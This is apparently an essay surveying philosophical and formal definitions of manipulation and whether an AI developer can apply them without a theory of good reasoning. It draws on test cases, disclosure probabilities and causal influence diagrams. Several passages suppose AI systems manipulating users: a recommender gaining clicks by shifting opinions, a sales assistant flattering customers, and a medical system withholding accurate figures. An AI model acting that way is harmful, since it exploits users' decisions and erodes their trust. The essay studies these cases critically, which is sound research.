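# Formal definitions of AI manipulation and whether they need a model of human rationality

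## What would a definition of manipulation without a theory of good reasoning look like?

Manipulation is influence on a person's beliefs, wants or choices that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion and that most people find objectionable. Rational persuasion gives someone reasons or evidence to assess. Coercion takes away their acceptable alternatives, as a robber with a gun does. Manipulative tactics include guilt trips, exaggeration, gaslighting and emotional blackmail, and philosophers have not agreed on what, if anything, unites them. Until recently, manipulation came up mostly as a side issue in debates about medical consent and advertising. It is now a practical problem for AI developers, who would like to keep systems used by hundreds of millions of people from manipulating anyone.

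Many proposed definitions describe manipulation as bypassing a person's reasoning, impairing it or exploiting its weak points. These definitions seem to require an account of how people ought to reason, and no such account is generally accepted. Anyone who wants to build a definition into an AI system therefore has a reason to look for one that doesn't depend on such an account.

### Why a prohibition needs a definition

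A sales manager can tell her staff not to manipulate customers and leave the rest to their judgement. An AI developer has to convert the same instruction into training data or an automatic check, so somebody must decide which replies count as manipulation. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists the difficulty of defining manipulation as an obstacle to monitoring for it, and describes its boundary with rational persuasion as contentious. Putting the boundary in the wrong place also does harm. The report says that measures against manipulation will probably curtail some useful educational, emotional and commercial applications.

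Measuring how far a system shifts people's beliefs does not establish whether it manipulated them. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues tabulate, with 2,190 participants, three rounds of conversation with an AI system lowered belief in conspiracy theories by 16.5 percentage points, and the effect persisted two months later. In another, with 8,221 participants, AI-written political propaganda shifted opinion by 21.2 points. Most readers will want to classify only the propaganda as manipulation, but the size of the effect does not help them justify that distinction.

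Manipulation may have no definition. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, last revised March 2026), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, covers several writers who think so. The philosophers Felicia Ackerman and Shlomo Cohen hold that no set of necessary and sufficient conditions captures manipulation. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein is also sceptical, but thinks an approximate definition is good enough for a legal right against certain forms of it. These views are a fair warning against demanding too much precision, but they don't remove the developer's problem. If manipulation is a loose family of cases, someone still has to decide how closely a new reply must resemble the clear ones, and will use some standard to do it.

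Definitions of manipulation in recent AI work tend to bring in a standard of reasoning through their wording. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) adopts an earlier definition on which persuasion appeals openly to conscious deliberation, while manipulation covertly subverts or undermines decision-making. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines manipulation as the part of persuasion that compromises a person's reasoning, and counts persuasion as rational only when the evidence withstands that person's rational scrutiny. The terms "undermine", "compromise" and "rational scrutiny" all seem to imply a comparison between how someone decided and a better way of deciding.

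Coercion doesn't require such a comparison. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) points out that coercion leaves the victim's capacity to decide intact, since she rationally takes the only option she has left. In manipulation, the fault seems to lie in how the victim decides.

### Three kinds of assumption

A definition of manipulation may assume a descriptive model of the person, a normative model of reasoning, and other value choices. A descriptive model predicts how someone will respond to an influence but does not evaluate the response. A normative model is a standard for how someone ought to form beliefs or make choices, given her evidence and aims.

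Decision theorists keep these two kinds of model apart, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017) explains. A puzzle from the economist Maurice Allais shows why. The first choice is between $1 million for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The second is between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. Many people take the certain million in the first choice and the chance of $5 million in the second. In an experiment by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, 17 of 29 subjects did so.

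Nobody who maximises expected utility (the value of each outcome weighted by its probability) can choose that way. Write *u* for the value of an outcome. Taking the certain million implies

0.11 *u*($1m) > 0.10 *u*($5m) + 0.01 *u*($0),

and trying for the $5 million in the second choice implies the reverse.

A seller with a good descriptive model could predict this pattern and arrange her offers to profit from it. Judging whether her customers made a mistake also requires a standard for how people should choose. Expected utility still has wide support as such a standard, even though most researchers have given it up as a description of how people choose. Someone who rejects the standard can accept all of the seller's predictions and still deny that the customers made a mistake.

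More data about a person's behaviour will not settle what she wants. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) imagine an observer who can predict everything a person will do. They represent what she wants as a reward function *R*, and the way she turns wants into action, including her biases, as a planner *p*. Her behaviour, or policy, is then π = *p*(*R*). The observer knows π and has to work out *p* and *R*, but for any reward function, some planner produces exactly the same behaviour. She could want exactly what she does and plan perfectly, want nothing and have a planner that ignores her wants, or want the opposite of everything she does and plan as badly as possible.

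All three readings fit the behaviour. Choosing the simplest reading does not help, because these absurd readings are among the simplest in any reasonable programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer has to add what they call normative assumptions, which cannot be learned from observing behaviour.

The paper suggests that an AI system may be manipulating a person when it pushes her into situations where her behaviour serves her own reward function very badly. But if we interpret her as a perfect planner, whatever she does is optimal, so by this standard nobody has ever manipulated her. This interpretation still predicts the same behaviour. However, the theorem concerns attempts to infer a person's wants and mistakes from her behaviour. It does not settle whether a definition of manipulation has to mention mistakes.

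Suppose a regulator proposes a rule under which an AI system manipulates a user whenever it moves her political opinions more than a fixed distance from where they would have been without the system. A descriptive model is enough to apply this rule, which contains no claim about how she ought to reason. The rule does contain other value choices. Someone had to choose to protect political opinions and not, say, taste in music. The user's opinions are here the "delicate state", the part of the world that designers do not want the system to use as a means. Someone also had to choose the baseline, the course of events with which to compare the system's effect.

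Carroll and colleagues argue that design choices like these can hide value judgements. For a system that recommends posts, "without the system" might mean random posts, the newest posts first, a competitor's recommendations or no platform at all. Some users would also drift towards more polarised views if left alone, and under the regulator's rule, a system that kept them moderate would be manipulating them.

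A definition is value-light if people can apply it without a normative model of reasoning and with few other value judgements. The regulator's rule meets the first condition, but whether it meets the second is debatable because "few" is a matter of degree.

A definition can also avoid moral terms without being value-light. Most philosophers do not define manipulation simply as wrongful influence, because that would settle by definition whether it can ever be justified. The definition "influence that leads people to draw bad inferences" does not mention wrongness, but applying it requires a theory of inference.

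### A diagram of influence

Much of the formal work describes influence with a causal model: a set of variables and, for each one, a function that gives its value from its direct causes and from chance. An analyst can replace one function with a fixed value, which is called an intervention, and calculate what follows. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use such models to study what an AI system stands to gain from its actions. Their causal influence diagrams have decision nodes, where the system chooses; utility nodes, for what it aims to maximise; and structure nodes for everything else. Arrows run from cause to effect and never form a loop. The smallest diagram that matters here is

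decision → user's state → utility

with a further arrow, in most cases, straight from the decision to the utility.

In an example from Everitt and colleagues, a system decides which posts to show a user, the user's state is her opinion, and the system's utility is the number of clicks. Clicks depend on the post and on the user's opinion, which the post may itself have changed. The model gives a different opinion and click rate depending on whether the decision is fixed at "political post" or "apolitical post". The causal path from post to opinion to clicks means that the system could gain clicks by changing the user's opinion, which they analyse as an instrumental control incentive.

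All of this is descriptive. The arrow into the user's state is the same whether a post changes her mind with a sound argument or by frightening her. The same diagram would describe a maths tutor if its nodes were labelled exercise, pupil's beliefs and test score. Drawing the diagram also takes judgement. The analyst must know what causes what, and Carroll and colleagues add that the boundary between a person's beliefs and her preferences is hard to draw cleanly, so two analysts might reasonably choose different nodes for the same user.

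### Five test cases

The cases below will serve to compare definitions. The adviser in the first four may be a person or an AI system.

1. The statistic: an adviser tells a patient that a hospital's infection rate is twice the national average, which is true and relevant to her choice of hospital.
2. The framing: an adviser describes an operation as having a 90% survival rate, where he could have said 10% mortality.
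3. The falsehood: an adviser says that the survival rate is 99%, knowing that it is 90%.
4. The nagging: an adviser urges the operation on the patient every day, quite openly, until she gives in.
5. The tutor: with the pupil's consent, a company optimises a maths tutor to change what the pupil believes about mathematics.

On the usual view, the statistic and the tutor are harmless and the falsehood and the nagging are manipulative. People disagree about the framing.

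The infection rate statistic seems the easiest of the five cases, but it closely resembles an example from Carroll and colleagues, in which someone who does not want you to board a plane tells you about real, recent crashes. In both cases, a true statement changes a belief, and the belief changes a choice. The cases seem to differ in how much weight each fact deserves. Describing the infection rate as "relevant" therefore already involves a judgement that a value-light definition will have to replace or do without.

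An operation's survival rate and its death rate carry the same information, yet some evidence suggests that patients more often accept the operation when they hear the survival rate. Defenders of such framing reply that the adviser has to use one wording or the other, or at least put one first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation gives a good answer to this. A passenger on a packed subway car cannot help bumping into people, but that does not entitle him to shove a rival for the same job out of the door. Similarly, an adviser who cannot avoid influencing a patient is not thereby entitled to steer the patient's choice on purpose. This answer does not show that every deliberate framing is manipulative, and the dispute remains open.

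Nagging is hard to classify because it hides nothing and need not involve any false statement. Carroll and colleagues propose that someone who knows about an influence and does not assent to it is coerced, which would make nagging coercion rather than manipulation. But they also report a definition on which coercion leaves the target only one acceptable choice, and a patient whose adviser nags her can still say no. By that definition she has not been coerced, yet it is hard to call the nagging rational persuasion.

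The tutor example matters because a tutor's whole purpose is to change its pupil's beliefs, and the pupil has asked it to.

A definition can fail by covering harmless influence or by leaving out clear manipulation. Some researchers have proposed counting all intentional influence as manipulation. This avoids any judgement about reasoning or harm, but it includes the tutor and the adviser who deliberately cites a relevant statistic. Restricting manipulation to covert influence excludes those two cases but wrongly excludes the nagging as well. Fixing one failure often causes the other, and adding exceptions by hand doesn't help because the list won't cover new cases. There is no agreed verdict on the framing case, so it is more useful to compare how much each definition has to assume before it gives any verdict.

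## Does "bypassing reason" presuppose a standard of good reasoning?

Gorin (2014) writes in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* that if the philosophical literature has a dominant view of manipulation, it is that manipulation bypasses or subverts the target's reason. But "bypassing reason" can mean at least four things. An influence might skip a person's deliberation altogether, work without her noticing, move her by something other than reasons, or interfere with her response to the reasons she has.

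Whether "bypassing reason" presupposes a standard of good reasoning depends on which of these readings a writer means. Psychologists could establish that an influence skipped deliberation or went unnoticed without taking a view on how people should decide, but they would need such a view to establish that it was non-rational or made someone respond badly to reasons. The table shows which of the five test cases count as manipulation under each reading.

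| | Statistic | Framing | Falsehood | Nagging | Tutor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual view | no | disputed | yes | yes | no |
| Skips deliberation | no | no | no | no | no |
| Hidden | no | probably | yes | no | mostly no |
| Non-rational | no | yes | unclear | yes | in part |
| Interferes with response to reasons | no, if she gives it due weight | depends on the reasons | yes | depends on the reasons | no, if the teaching is sound |

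### Influence that skips deliberation

The stock example of bypassing reason is subliminal advertising, in which a message too brief to notice makes people want a Coke. Hypnosis and behavioural conditioning are other examples. The philosopher Robert Noggle, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation, thinks that people almost certainly exaggerate the power of these techniques, but that they would clearly be manipulation if they worked as advertised. He adds Eric Cave's idea of "motive manipulation", which works on motives a person is not conscious of, as distinct from her concerns, the things she consciously favours. Cave does not claim that all manipulation is like this.

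Two descriptive facts would settle such a case: whether the message reached awareness, and whether the person weighed anything up before she acted. An investigator needs some idea of what deliberation is to notice its absence, and such ideas tend to involve good reasoning. Gorin, for instance, describes people's rational capacities partly in terms of the basic canons of logic. But this matters little when nothing resembling deliberation took place.

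Few real cases are so extreme. A patient who believes the adviser's false claim of a 99% survival rate may deliberate very carefully, and a patient who gives in to nagging usually knows why she is doing it. Guilt trips and gaslighting do not entirely remove deliberation either.

### Hidden influence

A less demanding idea is that the influence escapes the person's attention while she deliberates. The political theorist Alan Ware suggested an early version in 1981, in which the target does not know or understand how someone is influencing her. In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2018) hold that manipulation is at its core hidden influence, meaning influence that the person is not conscious of and could not easily become conscious of. Alan Strudler makes the more limited claim that it is sufficient for manipulation, but not necessary, that a chain of events changes someone's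 behaviour "only because the person is unaware of that chain".

Strudler's idea can be written as a comparison of probabilities. Let *x* be the choice that the influencer wants. The influence depends on concealment if

P(*x* | influence, undisclosed) > P(*x* | influence, disclosed),

where "disclosed" means that someone has explained the influence to the person before she chooses. Strudler's "only because" is stronger. It requires the whole effect to disappear:

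P(*x* | influence, disclosed) ≤ P(*x* | no influence) < P(*x* | influence, undisclosed).

The conditions after the bar are interventions, as in a causal model.

In an invented example, 50% of patients accept an operation when the adviser gives its mortality rate, 70% when he gives its survival rate, and 55% when he gives the survival rate and explains how the wording sways people. If we treat the mortality wording as the "no influence" baseline, the explanation removes 15 of the 20 percentage points that the survival wording added. The framing depends on concealment but does not quite meet Strudler's stronger condition.

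The falsehood easily meets both conditions, because explaining it means telling the patient that the true rate is 90%. A patient who learns why the adviser mentioned the hospital's infection rate will probably still care about infections, and explaining the nagging tells her nothing she didn't already know.

An experimenter could estimate all these probabilities by randomly assigning patients to groups. She would not have to judge whether accepting the operation is sensible, or whether people ought to respond identically to two wordings of the same fact. She also would not have to separate reasoning from other mental processes, as someone looking for skipped deliberation must. Hidden influence therefore relies less on value judgments than the other three readings.

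The disclosure test still requires someone to decide whether disclosure covers only the technique or also the influencer's purpose. A patient who hears that her adviser is trying to steer her might also reject sound advice out of irritation, and the test would then wrongly count an honest statistic as a hidden influence. The test could also miss a hidden influence. If the survival wording kept influencing the patient after the explanation, much as a visual illusion persists after it is explained, the two probabilities would be equal, even though she originally had no idea that the wording was affecting her.

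Some harmless influences also work best when nobody explains them. To restore the pupil's confidence, the maths tutor might set a few easy problems after each failure. This might work less well if the pupil knew why the problems were easy, but few parents would object to it. So Strudler's condition may not be sufficient either, unless we accept that some manipulation is harmless.

The political theorists Dowding and Oprea instead use disclosure to measure how manipulative an influence is, with a "hypothetical disclosure test". They use two other conditions, which they call Suitable Reason and Testimonial Honesty, to decide whether it is manipulative at all. Disclosure seems better suited to measuring degree than to giving a yes-or-no verdict, since a small drop in probability could have many causes.

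In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), Susser and colleagues define online manipulation as covert influence that targets and exploits people's "decision-making vulnerabilities", so concealment alone is not enough. The vulnerability condition would probably exclude the easy maths problems. It also seems to bring back the standard of reasoning, because calling something a vulnerability suggests that the person's decision-making can go wrong there.

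### Influence in plain view

Nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure are easy to notice. In an example from Sunstein's *Manipulation*, a father wants his adult child to visit him in a remote part of California. He points out that he raised the child for years, that it wasn't always fun, and that he may not live much longer. The child can see exactly what he is doing, so if this is manipulation, manipulation doesn't have to be hidden.

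Radim Belohrad replies that only the manipulator's intention has to be hidden, and that manipulators always project intentions that differ from their real ones. Gregory Whitfield similarly requires methods that obscure the manipulator's intentions and make them deniable. This fits Iago, who talks openly to Othello about Othello's wife while pretending to be his friend. It also fits an adviser who exaggerates the benefits of an operation, since the exaggeration works better if the patient thinks he is impartial.

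Manipulators do not always hide their aims. As Noggle points out, when a teenager nags for a new phone, everyone in the house knows what he wants. Adolescents who press a friend to smoke are also open about what they want. Whitfield replies that a manipulator needs only plausible deniability. Noggle doubts that this reply is enough, because it is not obvious that a nagger must be able to deny his aim for the nagging to work or to count as manipulation.

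Defenders of the hidden-influence account could instead accept that nagging is not manipulation and object to it on other grounds. That position would be consistent, and it would not contradict Strudler's claim, since he never said that all manipulation is hidden. A developer who accepted it would need a separate rule against wearing users down. The rule could be descriptive, such as a limit on how often a system repeats a request after a refusal, but someone would have to choose the limit.

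### Non-rational influence

Joseph Raz distinguishes manipulation from coercion by saying that manipulation leaves a person's options alone and "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". This wording is openly normative, because we can't know that something has perverted a person's decision-making unless we know how it should have gone.

One could try to make the idea descriptive by listing the kinds of influence that count as non-rational, such as fear, repetition, flattery and choice of wording. An observer could then check each case against the list. The nagging would be manipulative, and so would the survival wording, because it adds no information to the mortality wording. The tutor would be manipulative whenever it praised the pupil to keep her going. The falsehood is harder to classify, because it gives the patient apparent evidence and she may reason from it correctly.

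The larger problem is that the list would include many other kinds of influence. Graphic pictures of the effects of smoking may tell smokers nothing new. Someone who appeals to the Golden Rule asks a listener to imagine being on the receiving end of an action. People dress up for job interviews, although a good suit is very weak evidence of what they are usually like. Most of us would hesitate to call any of this manipulation. We could use the word neutrally and call these permissible forms of manipulation, but then we would need to know what separates them from the impermissible forms.

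A natural repair is to broaden the idea of reason so that some emotional appeals count as rational persuasion, because emotions can be fitting, as fear is in response to lung cancer. Noggle objects that we then have to say which emotional appeals are manipulative, and this is close to the question the definition was supposed to answer.

Noggle's objection completes a dilemma for defining manipulation as bypassing reason. If "bypassing reason" means that reason plays no part, the definition misses nearly all manipulation. If it means any non-rational influence, the definition covers a great deal of ordinary decent behaviour. Someone who tries to avoid both problems by separating good emotional appeals from bad ones needs the distinction that the definition was supposed to provide. Noggle claims only that the obvious versions fail, not that no better one is possible. The dilemma is less damaging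 to someone who already has a theory of fitting emotions and will defend it. That person can apply the definition, but it is no longer value-light.

### Interference with a person's response to reasons

Several philosophers accept that manipulation needs a standard of reasoning and try to describe what it does to reasoning. Jason Hanna suggests that at least some kinds of manipulation intentionally use non-rational means in a way that worsens the target's deliberation. Massimo Renzo (2025) describes a manipulator as someone who intentionally interferes with another person's efforts to respond adequately to her reasons, so that she either fails to do what she has reason to do or does it for the wrong reason. On Renzo's account, the manipulator exploits the other person's rational faculties rather than bypassing them. Gorin (2018) proposes that manipulation is influence that deliberately fails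 to track reasons.

These accounts deal better with emotion. A frightening picture on a cigarette packet may help a smoker give her health the weight it deserves. In Gorin's contrasting example, officials use a compliant press to frighten the public into accepting a security bill that increases the officials' power. Since both influences use fear, an investigator who wants to tell them apart needs to know what people would have thought without it, which is a descriptive question. The investigator also needs to know whether people now give safety too much weight, and that is a normative question.

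The standard also has to specify whose reasons count and in what sense. Noggle lists objective, subjective, strategic, procedural, substantive, ecological, moral and prudential notions of reason, and says that accounts of this kind are hard to evaluate until their proponents choose among them. The choice changes verdicts, as two of Gorin's cases show.

In one case, a ninety-year-old patient wants every treatment that might extend her life. Her doctor thinks one expensive treatment is futile and has already decided not to provide it. To avoid hurting her, he tells her truthfully that 10% of patients do not survive it, knowing that she would have insisted on it if he had said that 90% do. She declines. By the standard of her own values, she has reasoned badly, and the doctor is responsible. But if he is right that someone younger should have the treatment, she has made the correct choice by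 the standard of all the reasons there are, including those she doesn't care about. He would then not count as manipulating her on an account that considers only whether she chose correctly, but he would on Renzo's, because she declined for the wrong reason.

In the opposite case, Jacques believes in God and is convinced that without God his life would not be worth living. His cousin James, who stands to inherit from him, presents him with the strongest arguments against God's existence, hoping that Jacques will kill himself, and he does. Jacques makes no mistake in his reasoning, given what he believed and valued. James has damaged Jacques's response to reasons only if the standard of good reasoning covers what Jacques ought to have valued.

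Nagging raises the same difficulty. A patient who agrees to an operation to end the nagging has responded to a genuine reason, since agreeing will end it. It is the wrong reason only if medical considerations should decide the matter.

A standard that judges people's values can also be used to dismiss their choices. Sarah Skwire made this complaint about *Phishing for Phools*, a book in which the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller describe many sales practices as manipulative. She thinks they infer manipulation from purchases they find irrational, and that this shows contempt for people poorer than themselves. Whether or not she is fair to them, an AI developer could easily make the mistake she describes. A system trained to prevent bad reasoning might treat a user's unusual choice as a sign that someone had manipulated the user.

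### Why people disagree about nudges

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein introduced the term "nudge" for a subtle, non-coercive influence that someone deliberately adds to a decision to get people to choose better. In a standard example, a cafeteria manager puts the healthier food at eye level. A customer who takes the salad because of its position may hardly have deliberated. She saw the salad but probably didn't know why it was there, and the manager could test whether that matters by putting up a sign explaining the placement. The height of a shelf is not a reason to eat what is on it, so the influence was non-rational. But if she wants to eat more healthily, the placement may still have brought her choice closer to her reasons.

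Two people could agree on all these facts and still disagree about whether the manager manipulated her. Noggle reports that philosophers have reached no consensus on which psychological mechanisms make a nudge manipulative. More psychological research alone is unlikely to produce a consensus, because part of the dispute is about which of these facts should count.

Sunstein writes that understanding manipulation requires some knowledge of how people depart from perfect rationality, which commits him to some idea of what perfect rationality is. Yet one can ask useful questions about his examples without that idea. In one example, a city makes clean energy the default for its customers and lets them opt out to save money. The city could tell them plainly about the default, its cost and its purpose, and count how many stay enrolled. If nearly all of them do, the policy does not depend on their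 ignorance, whatever a perfectly rational customer would have chosen.

Even nudges that only supply information involve a choice about which facts to present. A food label that lists calories directs attention to health and away from taste, even if every number on it is correct. Similarly, the adviser in the first test case mentioned the hospital's infection rate when he could presumably have mentioned other true things.

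### Manipulating someone who reasons well

Gorin's main argument against the dominant view is that people can be manipulated while reasoning properly. In one example, Jones, a presidential candidate, needs the votes of religious conservatives. He quotes Scripture at his rallies, although he is very sceptical about God and the Bible. Voters infer that he is like them and treat this as a reason to support him. Jones has not bypassed their rational capacities, because his plan depends on their drawing this inference.

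One might answer that he subverted those capacities by giving them false information. Gorin therefore offers a case in which the voters reach the right answer. Green runs for president only to reduce greenhouse gas emissions, and knows she would lose if she said so. She finds out which other policies are popular, argues for them persuasively and wins. Most of her supporters oppose the climate policies she then pursues. Gorin stipulates that the popular policies were correct, so her supporters voted for good reasons. He still thinks she manipulated them.

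Gorin's verdict on Green is questionable because a voter who never learns a candidate's main aim lacks something relevant to her vote. But this objection concerns what Green hid from the voters rather than how they reasoned. The disclosure comparison handles both politicians if disclosure includes their purposes. Jones would lose votes if his audience knew that he didn't believe what he was quoting, and Green would lose votes if her audience knew why she was running.

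The same is true of persuasion by selected evidence. *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* (Breakey, 2023) describes a case in which Anna wants to convince Bob of her pro-choice view of abortion. She deliberately leaves out some facts about fetal development that would make him hesitate, because she believes he would draw the wrong conclusion from them. Everything she says is accurate, and she sincerely believes her conclusion. Breakey calls this "rational manipulation".

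Breakey's definition has five conditions. The persuader must be trying to convince a listener of a claim, must believe that the claim is true and justified, must know of true information that the listener might count as important evidence against it, and must withhold that information for fear that it would mislead the listener. The listener must also have no compelling reason to expect the persuader to withhold it. Breakey argues that such persuasion fails a "sunlight test", because it cannot work if the listener understands and consents to it.

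This case is awkward for accounts, such as Hanna's, that require the influence to make deliberation worse. If Anna is right about the facts and about Bob, hearing the facts would have led him into error, and leaving them out brought his belief closer to what the evidence supports. The condition would then be hard to meet, at least if deliberation is judged by its outcome. Someone could insist that Bob deliberates worse whenever he lacks facts that he would consider relevant, but that standard relies on Bob's view of relevance, whether or not it is a good one.

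Breakey's own conditions mostly concern what Anna believes and intends and how she expects Bob to react, with little about how Bob ought to reason. The main normative element is the condition about Bob's expectations, which requires judging whether he had a compelling reason to expect a one-sided case. For example, jurors know that rules of evidence keep some information from them, and customers know that salespeople promote their products. Not every omission counts, either. A persuader who is short of time may choose her most important points, and Breakey allows her to put the strongest evidence first.

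Some roles create conflicting expectations. A customer whose best friend sells cars may expect the friend to be franker with her than another salesperson would be. A patient may expect her doctor to focus on medical science, but because doctors must obtain informed consent, she may also expect to hear anything she would consider relevant. A doctor who withholds a true and alarming fact might then be manipulating her, even if she would have given it far too much weight.

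## Do accounts based on faults, weaknesses or carelessness avoid that standard?

Some philosophers define manipulation by the faulty state of mind a manipulator tries to produce, the weakness he plays on, the pressure he applies, or his lack of concern for the other person's reasons, rather than by whether it bypasses reason. A developer might hope that one of these definitions avoids the need for a theory of good reasoning.

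### Trickery and its ideals

Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, treats manipulation as an attempt to lead someone astray. He describes a person's beliefs, desires and emotions as three levers, each with an ideal setting. Her beliefs should be true, and she should attend only to the relevant ones. Her desires should fit her beliefs about what she has most reason to do. Her emotions should suit the situation and draw her attention to what is important in it. Someone manipulates her by trying to move a lever further from its ideal setting.

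This trickery account covers cases that look very different. A charity that doesn't tell donors how much of its income goes on managers' salaries is keeping a relevant fact from them. Satan reminds the fasting Christ that he could turn stones into bread, trying to produce a desire that conflicts with Christ's own judgement. In another of Noggle's cases, Hansel sulks because Gretel wants Lebanese food and it is her turn to choose. He is trying to make her give his preference more weight than it should have, not to change her beliefs, since she already knows what he wants.

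The account also explains why some emotional appeals are innocent, which was a problem for definitions based on non-rational influence. Someone might describe starving children vividly so that a listener gives their suffering its proper weight. Noggle calls this "non-rational counselling", because it moves the listener towards the ideal.

These ideals are a normative model of reasoning, and an unusually broad one, since they cover feelings as well as beliefs and choices. In *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, Barnhill gives two cases that show how much a judgment of manipulation can depend on them. A bakery puts fresh cookies in an open window so that the smell will attract customers. Someone selling a house bakes cookies before a viewing so that the smell will make buyers keener. A psychologist might describe both influences in the same way. Barnhill thinks that only the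 house seller is manipulating anyone, because the smell of cookies is an acceptable motive for buying cookies but a poor one for buying a house.

### Whose ideals?

Noggle concedes that we have no procedure for deciding which information is relevant, or whether a situation calls for anger or mere annoyance. He therefore considers whether the definition should use objective ideals, the target's ideals or the influencer's.

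The options fit into one formula. Let *s*₀ be the state of mind the target would otherwise be in, *s*₁ the state the influencer is trying to produce, and *d*(*s*, *I*) the distance by which a state *s* falls short of a set of ideals *I*. The influencer acts manipulatively if

*d*(*s*₁, *I*) > *d*(*s*₀, *I*).

Noggle chooses the influencer's own view of what is ideal for the target. Suppose Smith thinks that Jones's anger is at 2 on a ten-point scale and that the situation calls for 4. Smith is manipulating Jones if he tries to raise Jones's anger to 9, but not if he tries to raise it to 4. It makes no difference whether 4 is really the right amount.

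One reason for this choice is that it makes manipulation resemble lying, which depends on what the speaker believes rather than on what is true. Another is that there is little point in forbidding people to manipulate if they can't tell when they are doing it. Jason Hanna prefers objective ideals. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Barnhill thinks ordinary usage is inconsistent on the question.

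The influencer-relative version lets an AI developer tell a system not to push people towards beliefs, desires or emotions that the system considers worse for them, without specifying which ones those are. But the system then needs its own views about how much a patient should worry about infections, or how much weight a 10% risk of death deserves. Any such views will come from training, whether or not anyone planned them. This approach therefore still relies on a normative model, which is harder to inspect inside the system than in a written rule.

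Under this version, whether the survival-rate framing is manipulative depends on the adviser's beliefs and aims. An adviser who thinks the mortality figure would frighten the patient more than the risk warrants can choose the survival figure without manipulating her. He is manipulating her if he thinks her fear would be warranted and chooses the survival figure to get her consent. That seems a reasonable way to treat a disputed case.

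Cases where the ideals conflict are harder to judge. An adviser might exaggerate a risk to bring a complacent patient's fear up to the proper level, which makes her belief worse and her emotion better. Noggle wants manipulation to include every lie, so he would presumably count this as manipulation. If the adviser instead frightened her with honest but selective information, someone would have to decide how much the improvement in her emotion can offset the damage to her belief.

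Noggle's account gives odd verdicts about people with unusual standards. He accepts that a sincere racist who stirs up racial fear is not acting manipulatively, though he may be doing something worse than manipulation. He says the same of a child who sulks because she honestly believes her wants matter more than other people's.

Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, takes this further with a character, Egon, who believes that the ideal state of anyone else's mind is whatever serves Egon. He deceives people and plays on their emotions, but he never leads them away from what he considers ideal for them, so under the definition he never manipulates anyone. The definition applies less often to people with more self-serving views of others, and Werner notes that one would expect the opposite. It also produces false positives, because if Egon in a weak moment treats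 someone honestly and kindly, he believes he is leading her astray and so, under the definition, is manipulating her.

Some AI systems might come to resemble Egon without anyone intending it. A sales assistant trained to maximise purchases could come to treat wanting to buy as the proper state for a customer, and its flattery would then comply with the rule. A medical system whose standard for how anxious patients should be is set too high might classify calm, accurate figures as manipulation and withhold them.

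Noggle could reply that Egon's beliefs are not about what is ideal for other people. Werner answers that we can't establish this without judging whether the beliefs are at least plausible. He compares them to a supposed biography of David Hume that matches nothing in Hume's life but much of Aretha Franklin's. Werner's answer may be too strong, since a belief can be about Paris even if it is wildly false.

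Another of Werner's objections matters more to someone writing a specification. The influencer must apply her own ideals to somebody else, but the definition doesn't specify how far she should put herself in the other person's place. Gorin's doctor, for example, steers a ninety-year-old patient away from a treatment she would have wanted. If he imagines himself in her bed with his own values, he may conclude that the risk ought to put her off. If he imagines having her values as well, he will conclude that it ought not to. But if he adopts all her values, he is no longer applying his own ideals. A developer would have to specify how far the system should adopt the patient's values, which would partly answer the question of how she ought to reason.

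The influencer-relative version is also hard to enforce. Noggle admits that outsiders can seldom know what someone considers ideal for another person, and he recommends encouraging people to examine their own intentions instead of relying on blame. That advice suits friends and families, but a developer has to check a system from the outside. Werner reports that Noggle later proposed using the influencer's standards to judge personal guilt and objective standards to decide questions of public policy, such as whether healthcare professionals should use nudges. Auditing an AI system used by millions of people looks much more like a policy question, so the developer still needs an objective account of good reasoning.

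Werner doubts that objective standards alone are satisfactory either. They imply that someone could manipulate a friend by changing her feelings in a direction that both of them, after serious reflection, believe to be ideal. Relying on the target's own standards would wrongly exclude some cases of manipulation. A woman who feels far too guilty may think she deserves to, and exploiting her guilt would then not count as manipulation.

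*Manipulation, injustice, and technology* does not have to attribute ideals to a machine, because it starts from the person influenced. It argues that technology can manipulate her whether or not it has intentions, and that her behaviour is manipulated if an injustice explains it in the relevant way. A developer who adopted this proposal would need a theory of injustice, which is about as controversial as a theory of reasoning.

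### Playing on a weakness

Joel Rudinow argued in 1978 that people manipulate others by deceiving them or by playing on their supposed weaknesses. In his main example, a man is about to leave for his weekly poker game when his wife tries to seduce him to keep him at home. He accuses her of manipulating him, and she cheerfully admits it. She hides nothing, but she uses a desire that he would rather not act on that evening. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum likewise argue that online manipulation must exploit a decision-making vulnerability, as well as being covert.

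A weakness is a weakness relative to some idea of how a person should function. Barnhill makes this explicit by defining it as a disposition that makes someone likely to fall short of ideals in a way that is typically not in her self-interest. An engineer might prefer a statistical definition. For each person *i*, let

τᵢ = P(*i* chooses *x* | influence) − P(*i* chooses *x* | no influence),

and call her susceptible if τᵢ is, say, more than two standard deviations above the population average. A company with enough data could estimate this without any view about how people ought to choose.

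Defining weakness as unusual susceptibility misses weaknesses that everyone shares. If the smell of baking makes nearly all house buyers keener by the same amount, none of them is unusually susceptible to it. In another of Barnhill's cases, a member of Congress recites a stream of unfamiliar programmes and acronyms, then holds up a chart with a plunging red line and says that the bill will wreck the economy. Confused listeners focus on the chart because people commonly look for a simple way to organise what they hear, a habit that normally serves them well.

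The same measure would also classify strengths as weaknesses. A patient who understands statistics may respond more than others to a hospital's infection rate, and a quick pupil will respond more than others to a good maths tutor. Replacing the comparison with a fixed limit on τᵢ doesn't help, because good evidence can have very large effects.

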